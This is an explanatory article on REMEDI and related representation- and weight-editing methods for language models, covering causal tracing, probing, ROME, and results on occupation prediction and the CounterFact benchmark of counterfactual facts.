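# Learned linear maps from attribute descriptions to entity representations for editing language models

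## How a language model represents an entity and its attributes

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To do this, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the vectors at the name of a person or thing carry much of the model's information about that entity. Several methods change a model's output about an entity by computing a vector from a description and adding it to the entity's vectors. For example, a learned map can turn the description "plays the oboe" into a vector. Adding that vector to the model's representation of John makes "the concert hall" a more likely continuation of "John went to work at". *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) uses this example to introduce REMEDI, a method that trains such a map.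 Related work on linear relational embeddings approximates how a model gets from a subject (Miles Davis) to a related object (trumpet), then inverts the approximation to edit the subject's representation.

Researchers study what a successful edit shows about how the model originally encoded the knowledge. They also study how far the edit's effects extend to differently worded prompts, other entities, facts that the new attribute implies, and other models. Most of the founding results come from GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021. It has six billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-J is small and old by current standards, so later sections identify which findings researchers have repeated on newer models.

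### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. The vector at one token after one layer is a hidden state, or representation. Each layer updates it by addition:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here i is the token's position and ℓ is the layer. The term a comes from attention, the only step that brings in information from other positions. In GPT-style models, that information comes only from earlier positions. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

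Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for example, splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and the model cannot combine all four until it reaches "nea". Researchers therefore usually take the hidden state at the last token of a name as the entity representation.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested the importance of the subject's last token with a procedure called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored every hidden state. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's input embeddings, which usually made the model's answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring a single stored state, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came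 back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring only the state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early site at the last subject token in the newer models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also found it in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and let every position draw on every other. Since the first token of a name can draw on the last in those models, one-way flow cannot fully explain the site. However, the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, and edits at the first subject token also worked fairly well.

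### Three stages of recall

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" as an example throughout. The fact behind it has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) explains how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete such prompts. Its analysis uses about 1,200 facts per model, all of which the model already got right.

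In the first stage, enrichment, the early and middle layers add many facts about the subject to its state, such as Davis's instrument, the trumpet, and his birthplace, Alton, Illinois. The model computes the state at "Davis" without using "plays the", so the state can't depend on which fact the prompt will ask for. Geva and colleagues converted the subject's state into vocabulary words, as if it were the model's final state, and took the 50 top-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, at layer 22 of GPT-J, these included "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". Close to half of the top tokens in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This test is lenient, because each subject had over a thousand qualifying tokens, many of them merely associated words. A comparison between components gives stronger evidence, since switching off ten consecutive early MLPs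 in GPT-2 cut the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

Next, information about the relation moves from "plays the" into the final position. In this prompt the final position is "the", so part of the information is already there. Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the non-subject words over a few neighbouring layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45% at the layers where blocking had the largest effect. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability most in later layers, by up to 60%. This order suggests that the final position receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

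In the last stage, attention extracts the attribute. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts and 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts, at least one attention update to the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top-scoring token. In the subject's own state, the answer ranked around 1,000th in the vocabulary on average, so attention must promote "trumpet" over many other tokens rather than just copy it.

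Later work keeps this outline but complicates it. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested recall in 17 models and found that the earliest attention layers contribute more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based ones. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early the entity's state needs no further processing. They froze the state at each layer in turn, starting from the input vectors, until the model gave the right answer. On average the state was ready by layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, but several layers had to contribute before that. For about four facts in five, they also found a second set of layers that could do the same job.

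In one of their experiments, they kept the right entity's finished state in all later layers but replaced its states in the earlier layers with those of a different entity. Llama then failed to produce the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56%. Later words evidently draw on an entity's states at several layers, so an edit that changes the entity representation at one layer may come after some of the old information has already reached those words.

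### Linear and affine maps

A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix W. An affine map then adds a fixed vector b, so that x becomes Wx + b; many papers loosely call this linear too. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and let

W = [2 0; 1 1] and b = (1, −1),

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. The input (1, 2) gives Wx = (2·1 + 0·2, 1·1 + 1·2) = (2, 3), and adding b gives (3, 2). If the first entry of the input rises by one, to (2, 2), the output becomes (5, 3), a change of (2, 1). The same step from any other starting point produces the same change: (5, 0) goes to (11, 4), and (6, 0) goes to (13, 5).

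A transformer layer is not an affine map. Its MLP contains a non-linear function that passes some inputs on and suppresses others, so the same change to the input can have a large effect at one point and none at another. If a single W and b could map the state at any musician's name to the state from which the model outputs the instrument, that would show that the model's long non-linear computation amounts to an affine map for that relation. REMEDI instead uses an affine map to turn the representation of an attribute's text into the edit vector, which it adds to the entity representation.

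### Reading a state and changing it

The older way to study hidden states is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on them without changing the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, gives the linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where Wh + b is an affine map of the hidden state h and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. To test whether the state at "Davis" encodes the musician's instrument, a researcher would collect the states for many musicians, fit W and b on some of them, and measure the accuracy on the rest.

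A probe's high accuracy shows that a model's representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe and the model separately, and nothing in the procedure ties the probe's success to the model's own predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison on the full data, starting from random vectors instead lowered accuracy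 from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Those were small networks of an older type, but *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about BERT, an early transformer, by removing a property from the representation and checking whether the model's word predictions changed. The properties that a probe could read well were not reliably the ones whose removal hurt the predictions, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses a property. A property that a probe can read does sometimes affect the model's output. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's states, which improved its subject–verb agreement on sentences designed to test it.

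Even within one model, whether a readable component affects the answer can depend on the layer. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen2.5 3B questions such as which continent Kenya is in, and isolated a component of the state at the end of the prompt that distinguishes a question about Kenya from one about China. The component was readable in early layers, but reversing it there had little effect. Reversing it at later layers changed the answer more than random changes of equal size did.

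Researchers intervene by changing an internal state while the model runs, letting the remaining layers compute as usual, and comparing the outputs. Causal tracing and attention blocking both work this way. An intervention meant to alter what the model outputs about an entity is called a representation edit. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and affects only the runs in which it is applied. A weight edit changes the parameters themselves, so its effect lasts across runs. For example, Meng and colleagues rewrote part of one MLP so that GPT-2 XL would place the Space Needle in Paris.

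A successful intervention shows that the output depends on the state at that place, but it shows less about where the knowledge is stored. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that weight edits can succeed in layers other than the ones where causal tracing locates a fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may succeed because it interrupts a step that recall has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. The same doubt applies to representation edits, because a trained map could produce a vector that changes the output as intended without matching any representation the model normally forms at a name.

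### A forerunner: entity states in BART and T5

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had already combined the two approaches by reading the states of entities and then altering them. They worked with BART and T5, models in which an encoder processes the whole input before a decoder writes the output. One of their datasets, Alchemy, contains short texts that list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Because the encoder works in both directions, the vectors at "the second beaker has 2 green" can reflect an instruction that comes three sentences later, which is not possible in GPT-J.

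A linear probe on those opening descriptions recovered a beaker's final contents 75.0% of the time for BART and 75.5% for T5. Assuming that nothing had changed would score 62.7%, and a probe on a network with random weights scored 64.9%, so the models' contribution is real but moderate. The probe got every beaker in a text right only 7.6% of the time for BART and 14.3% for T5. The information was concentrated in each beaker's own description, since probing the description of a different beaker did barely better than always guessing the most common outcome. Location mattered far less in the second dataset, built from text adventure games, where reading an object's condition from the mention of another object lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

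For the intervention, Li and colleagues wrote two texts that began with the same descriptions of the beakers. The first text ended by draining the first beaker, and the second ended by draining the second beaker. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors at the second beaker's description with the corresponding vectors from the second text. No input had produced this combination, which should represent both beakers as empty. The decoder then generated the next instruction, which passed if it avoided pouring from, mixing or draining either empty beaker. With T5, 75.4% of instructions passed, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two sets of unmixed vectors. With BART, 57.7% passed, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

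This goes beyond what a probe can establish, because swapping the vectors changed the output in the direction Li and colleagues had predicted. But the setting was very simple, with a handful of objects, and for this test they used synthetic text on which they had also fine-tuned the models. They could also copy only a state that the encoder had already produced, so to make the second beaker empty, they needed a text in which someone had emptied it.

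## REMEDI: training a map from a sentence to an edit

REMEDI, short for representation mediation, computes its edits from a description, whereas Li and colleagues copied their vectors from a second text. Hernandez and colleagues posted the method in April 2023 and published it in 2024 at COLM, a conference on language modelling. They train an affine map by applying its edits inside a language model whose weights stay fixed, and adjusting the map until the edited model assigns high probability to the right words.

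### From a description to a new entity state

Take the prompt "John went to work at" and the attribute "plays the oboe". The language model first processes the attribute's text, and REMEDI averages the hidden states of its tokens at one chosen layer. The average, h_attr, is a single vector however long the description is. The affine map turns it into an edit vector, W h_attr + b. REMEDI then adds the edit vector to h_entity, the state at the last token of "John" in the prompt:

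z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

The vector z replaces h_entity only at that token and layer. The remaining layers run as usual, so the tokens in "went to work at" can attend to the altered state. In GPT-J each state has 4,096 entries, so W has about 16.8 million. Hernandez and colleagues train one W and one b per dataset and use them for every name and attribute in it.

For an invented example, suppose that states have only two entries, and that the later layers treat the first entry as a score for "lawyer" and the second as a score for "nurse". The state at "Anita" is (1, 2), so the model favours "nurse". The text "is a lawyer" gives h_attr = (1, 3), and training has produced

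W = [0 1; 0.5 0] and b = (0, −1).

Then W h_attr = (0·1 + 1·3, 0.5·1 + 0·3) = (3, 0.5), and adding b gives the edit vector (3, −0.5). The new state is z = (1, 2) + (3, −0.5) = (4, 1.5), so "lawyer" now has the higher score. If these were the model's only two words, applying softmax to the scores would show the probability of "lawyer" rising from 27% to 92%.

The example also shows why REMEDI needs a map. Adding h_attr directly would give (2, 5), and "nurse" would still rank first. The tokens of a sentence about a lawyer may represent that information along different directions from the ones later layers use at a person's name, and W translates between the two.

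### The same edit for every entity

The entity's state does not appear in W h_attr + b, so a user can compute REMEDI's vector for "is a lawyer" once, store it, and add it to the representation of any name. Hernandez and colleagues also use the map as a probe by comparing the vector with an entity's unedited state.

The same property makes old facts harder to remove. Suppose Joe's state is (0, 5), a much stronger "nurse" state than Anita's. The edit (3, −0.5) takes it to (3, 4.5), so "nurse" still scores higher than "lawyer". The edit would have to subtract more from the second entry, but the map doesn't take Joe's state as input, so it can't adjust the edit for him. It can only learn that an edit for "lawyer" should lower the scores of other occupations in general.

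A larger vector can overcome this. Doubling the edit would take Joe to (6, 4). Because a transformer rescales each state before its attention and MLP steps, a large addition also shrinks the relative contribution of the original state. When Hernandez and colleagues edited famous entities, the edit vectors were larger than the states they changed. Such a large vector risks overwhelming attributes that should have stayed.

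The vector may still contain some information about the entity, because in the experiments the attribute's text follows the entity's name. REMEDI averages only the tokens after the name, but attention lets those tokens take in information from it. The formula allows a vector to be reused with other names, but the occupation experiment below does not test how well this works, because it always adds a vector to the name of the person whose biography produced it.

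### Training through a frozen model

Each training example has a prompt, the entity's position in it, the text of an attribute, and a target word that should follow if the entity has the attribute. Hernandez and colleagues insert z, let the model predict the next words, and calculate a loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how each adjustable number affects the loss, then runs back through the layers above the edit, but they change only W and b.

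The target loss rewards the edit for producing the intended word:

L_target = −log p(target word | prompt, with z in place of h_entity)

In the invented example, where the target is "lawyer", this loss falls from 1.31 before the edit to 0.08 after it. It is the only loss term that pushes the map towards the attribute.

The prior loss deals with facts that the model already associates with the entity. For London Bridge, GPT-J strongly favours continuations about London, and the new attribute might place the bridge in Arizona. The target loss improves whenever "Arizona" gains probability, even if "London" stays ahead, so Hernandez and colleagues add a term that penalises the old word:

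L_prior = log p(old word | prompt, with z in place of h_entity)

Because a logarithm has no lower limit, this term keeps rewarding reductions in the old word's probability even when that probability is already tiny. *Measuring and Manipulating Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, used plain probabilities in both losses, so the reward fades as the old word's probability approaches zero.

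A map trained on these two terms alone could learn an edit that makes the target word likely everywhere, so that "concert" might follow directly after "John". The third term compares the edited and unedited models at each token between the entity and the final prediction:

L_KL = Σ KL(p_edited ∥ p_original)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose that after "John went" the unedited model gives "to" 90% and "concert" 10%, while the edited model gives each of them 50%. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. It grows fastest when the edit raises the probability of a word that was very unlikely before, such as a target word in the wrong place. But the term also discourages some reasonable changes, because the fact that John is an oboist could properly affect the words right after his name.

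The full loss combines the three:

L = L_target + λ1 L_prior + λ2 L_KL

The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much the prior and KL terms count. Hernandez and colleagues trained for at most 20 passes through the data and stopped early if the loss on 500 held-out examples had not improved for two passes.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas name the need for training data as the method's main limitation. A user must have examples from the same domain in this four-part format, and a map trained on one model's states does not work for another model. Training also takes more memory than ordinary use of the model, even though the model's weights stay fixed. In *REMEDI*, the public code for the method, they warn that GPT-NeoX, a larger relative of GPT-J, is too big for most single graphics processors once the calculation includes gradients. After training, a new description requires only a pass through the model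 and one matrix multiplication.

### Why a classifier would not do

Hernandez and colleagues considered a simpler procedure, which would have followed Li and colleagues more closely. They could have trained W and b to predict whether an entity representation encodes an attribute:

p(attribute | entity) = σ(h_entityᵀ W h_attr + b)

Here b is a single number, and σ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The score measures how far h_entity points in the direction W h_attr. Adding W h_attr to the entity's state would therefore always raise the classifier's estimate, whether or not the language model's output changed. They rejected this option because information that a probe can read may not influence generation, as *Amnesic Probing* and Ravichander and colleagues had shown. A probe can also score well by memorising word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning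 from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes.

Even when the model does use the information, the best vector for detecting it can differ from the best vector for changing it. Suppose the first entry of a state contains an occupation signal plus an unrelated quantity, such as sentence length, and the second entry contains only that unrelated quantity. The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the second entry from the first and leaves only the occupation signal. Used as an edit, (1, −1) moves the occupation signal no further than (1, 0) would, and it also disturbs the length information.

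Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For each concept, they calculated a series of vectors ranging from one suited to classification to the mean difference, which is the average state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. They used each vector as both a probe and an edit, and compared the edits at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally.

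At the main layer studied, the best probe ranked a positive example above a negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with only 60–89% for the mean difference. Yet the best edits lay closer to the mean difference than to the probe. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. When used as an edit, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness. For sentiment it had 99–111%, so the vector that detects a concept sometimes changes it as well as the mean difference does.

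These results support avoiding a classifier, although truthfulness and sentiment are not attributes of named entities. They do not measure what REMEDI's training adds, because Sadeghi and Becker calculated all of their vectors from averages and variances and optimised none through the model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a study of how to steer a model's reasoning, does optimise through the model, again because a probe's direction may not steer best. Its training produces the added vector itself, whereas REMEDI's produces a map that can compute vectors for descriptions outside its training data.

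### Predicting occupations from biographies

GPT-J sometimes completes a prompt in a way that contradicts the text just before it. In one example, it described Anita as a nurse right after a sentence about her law office. To test whether REMEDI could correct such errors, Hernandez and colleagues used short biographies from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of gender bias in occupation classifiers that collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations.

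Hernandez and colleagues took one sentence from each biography, skipping the opening sentence because it often states the occupation. They reduced the person's name to a first name without titles such as "Dr." The prompt ended with the name and "has the occupation of". They compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the 28 occupations and counted the answer as correct if the true occupation had the highest probability. They sampled 5,000 people for training and another 5,000 for testing.

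REMEDI computed h_attr from the same biographical sentence, so at test time the edit contained only information that the prompt could also supply. It applied the edit to the last mention of the name, at layer 12. Maps trained at other early and middle layers performed similarly. Hernandez and colleagues also set λ1 to zero, because GPT-J should not strongly associate a first name alone with any occupation.

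With the biography in the prompt, the edit raised GPT-J's accuracy from .55 to .71, a net gain of about 800 people. With only the name in the prompt, it raised accuracy from .05 to .66. Fluency, measured by how varied the generated word sequences were, hardly changed in either case.

The increase from .05 should be compared with what a map could score without using the sentences. Guessing at random among the 28 occupations would score about .04, but always answering "professor" would score about .30 if the test sample has the same proportions as the full dataset, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues report 118,400 biographies of professors. A map could reach .30 through b alone, by adding a fixed "professor" vector to every name. GPT-J's .66 is far higher, so the map must have used the sentences.

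Hernandez and colleagues trained the map only on prompts without a biography, but the improvement from .55 to .71 was measured on prompts that included one. When the biography comes first, attention can already have brought information from it into the model's state at the person's name. The edit still helped when that state contained some of the relevant information, even though the map was trained on states that contained almost none.

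But the map was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-J had no training for the task. GPT-J might have ranked a synonym above the correct label, so Hernandez and colleagues call its unedited score a lower bound. The map could learn which words the dataset uses as labels and how common each one is. This helps explain why the edit alone (.66) did better than the biography alone (.55), even though both came from the same sentence. Some of the gain may therefore reflect knowledge of the dataset rather than a repair of GPT-J's failure to use its context.

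Individual outputs show the same pattern. When a sentence described Emily's work in reconstruction and trauma of the limbs, GPT-J called her a physical therapist without the edit and a surgeon with it, which fits the sentence better. When another described Jamie as a trainer of athletes, mostly golfers, GPT-J called him a professional golfer without the edit and a professor of dietetics with it. Hernandez and colleagues mark this as a success, but the sentence does not mention diet or a university. Other edited outputs were plainly wrong, such as one that described Mason, a dental school graduate, as an attorney with a law degree.

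The experiment doesn't show how far the new attribute carries over to other prompts, because the training and testing prompts all ended with "has the occupation of". The map could have learned to make a particular word likely after that phrase without giving the person the wider properties of a surgeon. After "surgeon", GPT-J went on to write that Emily taught surgery at a medical school, but an unedited model could have done the same once "surgeon" was in the text.

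### Two other models

Hernandez and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment on the smaller GPT-2 XL and on Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The table gives the accuracy in each condition.

| Model | Biography, no edit | Biography and edit | Name only, no edit | Name only and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | .079 | .084 | .01 | .27 |
| GPT-J | .55 | .71 | .05 | .66 |
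| Llama 2 13B | .71 | .72 | .04 | .64 |

For GPT-2 XL, the edit raised accuracy from .01 to .27 when the prompt had only the name. Always answering "professor" would probably do at least as well, so this is weak evidence that the map conveyed the content of the sentences. Accuracy fell to .084 when the biography was also present, so the map, which was trained without context, failed to transfer to use in context as it had in GPT-J. The biography may have changed the state at the name so much that the edit no longer fitted it, or it may have drawn the later words' attention away from the name. The accuracies don't show which explanation is correct.

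In Llama 2, the edit worked almost as well as in GPT-J when the prompt had only the name, so a single affine map could convey occupations in a larger model from a different family. With the biography in the prompt, though, the gain was only .01, about what chance would produce on a test of 5,000 people.

One explanation is that Llama 2 already uses the biography well, so the edit has little to correct. Another is that the test has a ceiling near .7, since Llama 2 without an edit and GPT-J with one both scored .71. A single sentence often does not determine the occupation. One described Ronald as a columnist and author of books on the American Civil War, but his label was "professor". If many sentences are like this, even a model that understood every sentence perfectly could not score much higher, and the test cannot show whether an edit would help Llama 2 on harder material.

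Under either explanation, there is less practical reason to use the edit in Llama 2 than in GPT-J, where it did better than putting the sentence in the prompt. In Llama 2, the prompt scored .71, while the edit scored .64 and required training a map first. The Llama 2 result for bare names is still useful evidence about encoding, because it shows that an affine function of a sentence's states can produce a change at a name that the later layers turn into the right answer.

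### What remains to correct in stronger models

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already handled most of their test prompts without REMEDI. They expected the same kinds of failure to persist in the best models, but in subtler forms and with more complex prompts, and later evidence only partly supports this.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine open-weight models short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences expressing them. They made some of the facts false by replacing people, places or dates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the sentences for false inputs scored only 0.05 lower in faithfulness than those for true inputs. For the largest models the scores were 4.92 and 4.94. Occasional failures resembled GPT-J's. For example, Llama 4 Scout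 received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the correct date, 1620.

Results were less favourable for summaries of longer documents. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 22 model versions on pairs of documents that differed only in one central claim, which agreed with what the model had learned in one document and contradicted it in the other. The models summarised the contradicting document faithfully less often, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version, and it was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

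These failures probably have a different cause from GPT-J's error about Anita. GPT-J had no earlier information about her that could conflict with the prompt, and Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap on topics where the models had no confident prior belief. The gap also grew most during preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. A model can therefore represent a document's claim correctly and still alter it in the summary. When that happens, adding the same claim to an entity's state would not address the cause.

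## Overwriting known facts about famous entities

In the occupation experiment, GPT-J had no earlier information about Anita or Emily. Famous entities are harder to edit because the model already associates facts with them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also tested REMEDI on CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements about real people, places and things. Meng and colleagues built it to evaluate weight edits.

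### The CounterFact benchmark

CounterFact has 21,919 records. Each gives a subject, a relation, the true object and a false object for the edit to insert. For example, the edit for the soccer player Megan Rapinoe replaces "soccer" with "tennis". Records also include rewordings of the prompt, prompts about similar subjects, and openings for longer texts.

Hernandez and colleagues trained one map on 5,000 records and tested it on another 5,000. They took the attribute text from one wording of the new fact, such as "plays the sport of tennis", and tested the edit on a different wording. They trained with the prior loss, which lowers the probability of the old object.

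Efficacy is the share of records in which the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. For Rapinoe, "tennis" must be more probable than "soccer".

The neighbourhood score measures whether an edit spreads to similar subjects. It is the share of prompts about those subjects for which the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the inserted one. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the field of Pierre Curie, a physicist. When they used an editing method called MEND, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist.

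The remaining measures use longer generated texts:

- Consistency compares the text about the edited subject with Wikipedia passages about others who really have the attribute. Text about Rapinoe should share words with passages about tennis players, and rare words count for more than common ones.
- Fluency measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences. It falls when the model repeats itself, as GPT-J did when an edit made it describe Viktor Klonaridis's greatest strength as "quarterback quarterback quarterback".
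- Essence compares what the model writes after "London Bridge is" before and after the edit. If the new text no longer describes a bridge, the score falls.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

The main competitor is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the weight edit with which Meng and colleagues moved the Space Needle to Paris. It treats the second matrix of one MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the activation inside the MLP at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over different preceding texts. Meng and colleagues search for a value v that makes the model output the new object, with a penalty for changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a". They then change the matrix so that it turns k into v:

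W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a matrix that describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. It can shift the output only along Λ, by an amount that depends on how closely the input resembles k. Suppose C is the identity matrix, W = [1 0; 0 1], k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 3). Then W_new = [1 0; 3 1], which sends k to v and leaves the key (0, 1) unchanged. But it sends (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 2.5), so a subject whose key partly resembles the edited one receives part of the edit.

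### Results on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues compared REMEDI with ROME and with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact. They also tried two changes to the prompt. One stated the new fact first, and the other replaced the entity with one that really has the attribute. For example, when the new fact was that Versace is headquartered in London, the prompt named Harrods instead of Versace.

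| Measure | Fact stated in the prompt | Another entity swapped in | REMEDI | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 80.2 | 79.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Neighbourhood | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.6 | 79.1 |
| Consistency | 21.6 | 33.0 | 33.6 | 23.5 | 43.0 |
| Fluency | 591.4 | 613.3 | 598.8 | 381.3 | 620.1 |
| Essence | 40.5 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 28.6 | 27.0 |

With REMEDI, the model ranked the new object above the old one much more often than when the prompt stated the new fact instead. This advantage held in Llama 2 13B, where efficacy was 98% for REMEDI and 84% for the prompt. In the occupation experiment, the edit had barely improved Llama 2's use of a biography. It evidently helped more here because prompting works less well when the prompt contradicts a known fact.

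Efficacy is a lenient measure, however, because it compares the probabilities of only two objects. If an edit meant to replace "soccer" with "tennis" left "tennis" at 2%, "soccer" at 1% and "basketball" at 60%, it would count as a success. In 816 of the 5,000 test records, GPT-J assigned the false object a higher probability than the true one even without an edit, so about a sixth of the edits had no known fact to overwrite. Efficacy was similar for both groups, at 98.8% for these records and 98.0% for those where the true object was originally more probable.

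Meng and colleagues also measured the average difference between the two objects' probabilities. For ROME in GPT-J, the difference was 99.4 percentage points on the edited prompt but 74.1 on paraphrases, even though 99.1% of the paraphrases counted as successes. Hernandez and colleagues report only the success rate for REMEDI, which does not measure how often GPT-J would have output the new object.

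### Why REMEDI's neighbourhood score is perfect

REMEDI scores 100 because the user adds the edit vector to Rapinoe's name in one prompt. A prompt about another soccer player contains no edited state, so GPT-J gives exactly its usual answer. Stating the fact in the prompt scores 100 for the same reason.

This also makes the comparison with ROME misleading. Hernandez and colleagues take ROME's score of 79.1 to mean that it changes about 21% of related facts. But in the original test by Meng and colleagues, GPT-J scored 83.0 before any edit, because it did not prefer the true object for every neighbour. ROME lowered that score to 78.9, a net loss of about four points, while fine-tuning lowered it to 10.3.

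The net loss may still understate ROME's side effects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that this kind of score detects a change only when the model's prediction for a neighbour shifts towards the object the edit inserted. If an edit to Rapinoe made the model describe another soccer player as a golfer, the score might not change. They recommend comparing the model's whole probability distribution before and after the edit.

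A harder test for REMEDI would name Rapinoe and a teammate in the same prompt, or require the system to determine when to apply an edit. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) includes a way to determine this. It learns a separate affine map for each fact and applies it to the last layer's state at the end of the prompt, but only if the prompt is close enough to stored examples of that fact. With a greater allowed distance, the edit worked on more paraphrases but also affected more unrelated prompts.

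In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared SAKE with weight edits on 120 CounterFact records. In Llama 2 7B, SAKE scored 84% for preserving unrelated facts, while ROME scored 91%. A representation edit can therefore lose its advantage in specificity when it has to select its own targets.

### Damage to the rest of the entity

REMEDI's consistency score of 33.6 is well below ROME's 43.0, but a higher score isn't necessarily better. Hernandez and colleagues treat GPT-J's text about a swapped-in entity that really has the attribute as a realistic upper bound, and that text scored 33.0. ROME's text resembled the reference passages more closely than this, possibly because ROME makes the model mention the new attribute unusually often.

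Essence is also hard to interpret, because a successful edit should change some of the description. Stating the fact in the prompt scored 40.5, but part of that score may come from failures, since a model that doesn't use the new fact will describe the entity much as before. REMEDI's 24.8 is far above the 7.5 for a different entity and close to the scores for ROME and fine-tuning, so REMEDI isn't unusually destructive by this measure.

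An edit to Leonhard Euler gives an example of the lost similarity. When the prompt stated that Euler's field was opera, GPT-J still described him as a mathematician. After the REMEDI edit, it described him as a composer who was born in Venice and studied in Rome. Opera may make an Italian birthplace more likely, but the edit also removed Euler's Swiss origin.

Other errors are harder to explain as consequences of the new fact. After an edit gave Wiener schnitzel a Japanese origin, GPT-J described it as a Japanese anime series. After another edit changed the network of the television series *My Name Is Earl* to CBS, the model also gave its air dates as 1972–73. Hernandez and colleagues caution that some of these problems come from GPT-J rather than the edits, since it may never have learned the right facts and sometimes repeats itself even without an edit. They suggest training on more data,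 or editing at other layers or at several layers at once.

Later representation edits have not solved this problem. Cao and colleagues tested whether an edit left the model's answers about the same subject's other relations unchanged. On 120 edits to facts about well-known entities in Llama 2 7B, SAKE scored 48%. Their own method, MEGA, which applies affine maps across a range of middle and late layers, scored 33%. ROME did only slightly better than SAKE, at 53%.

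### Attributes absent from the training data

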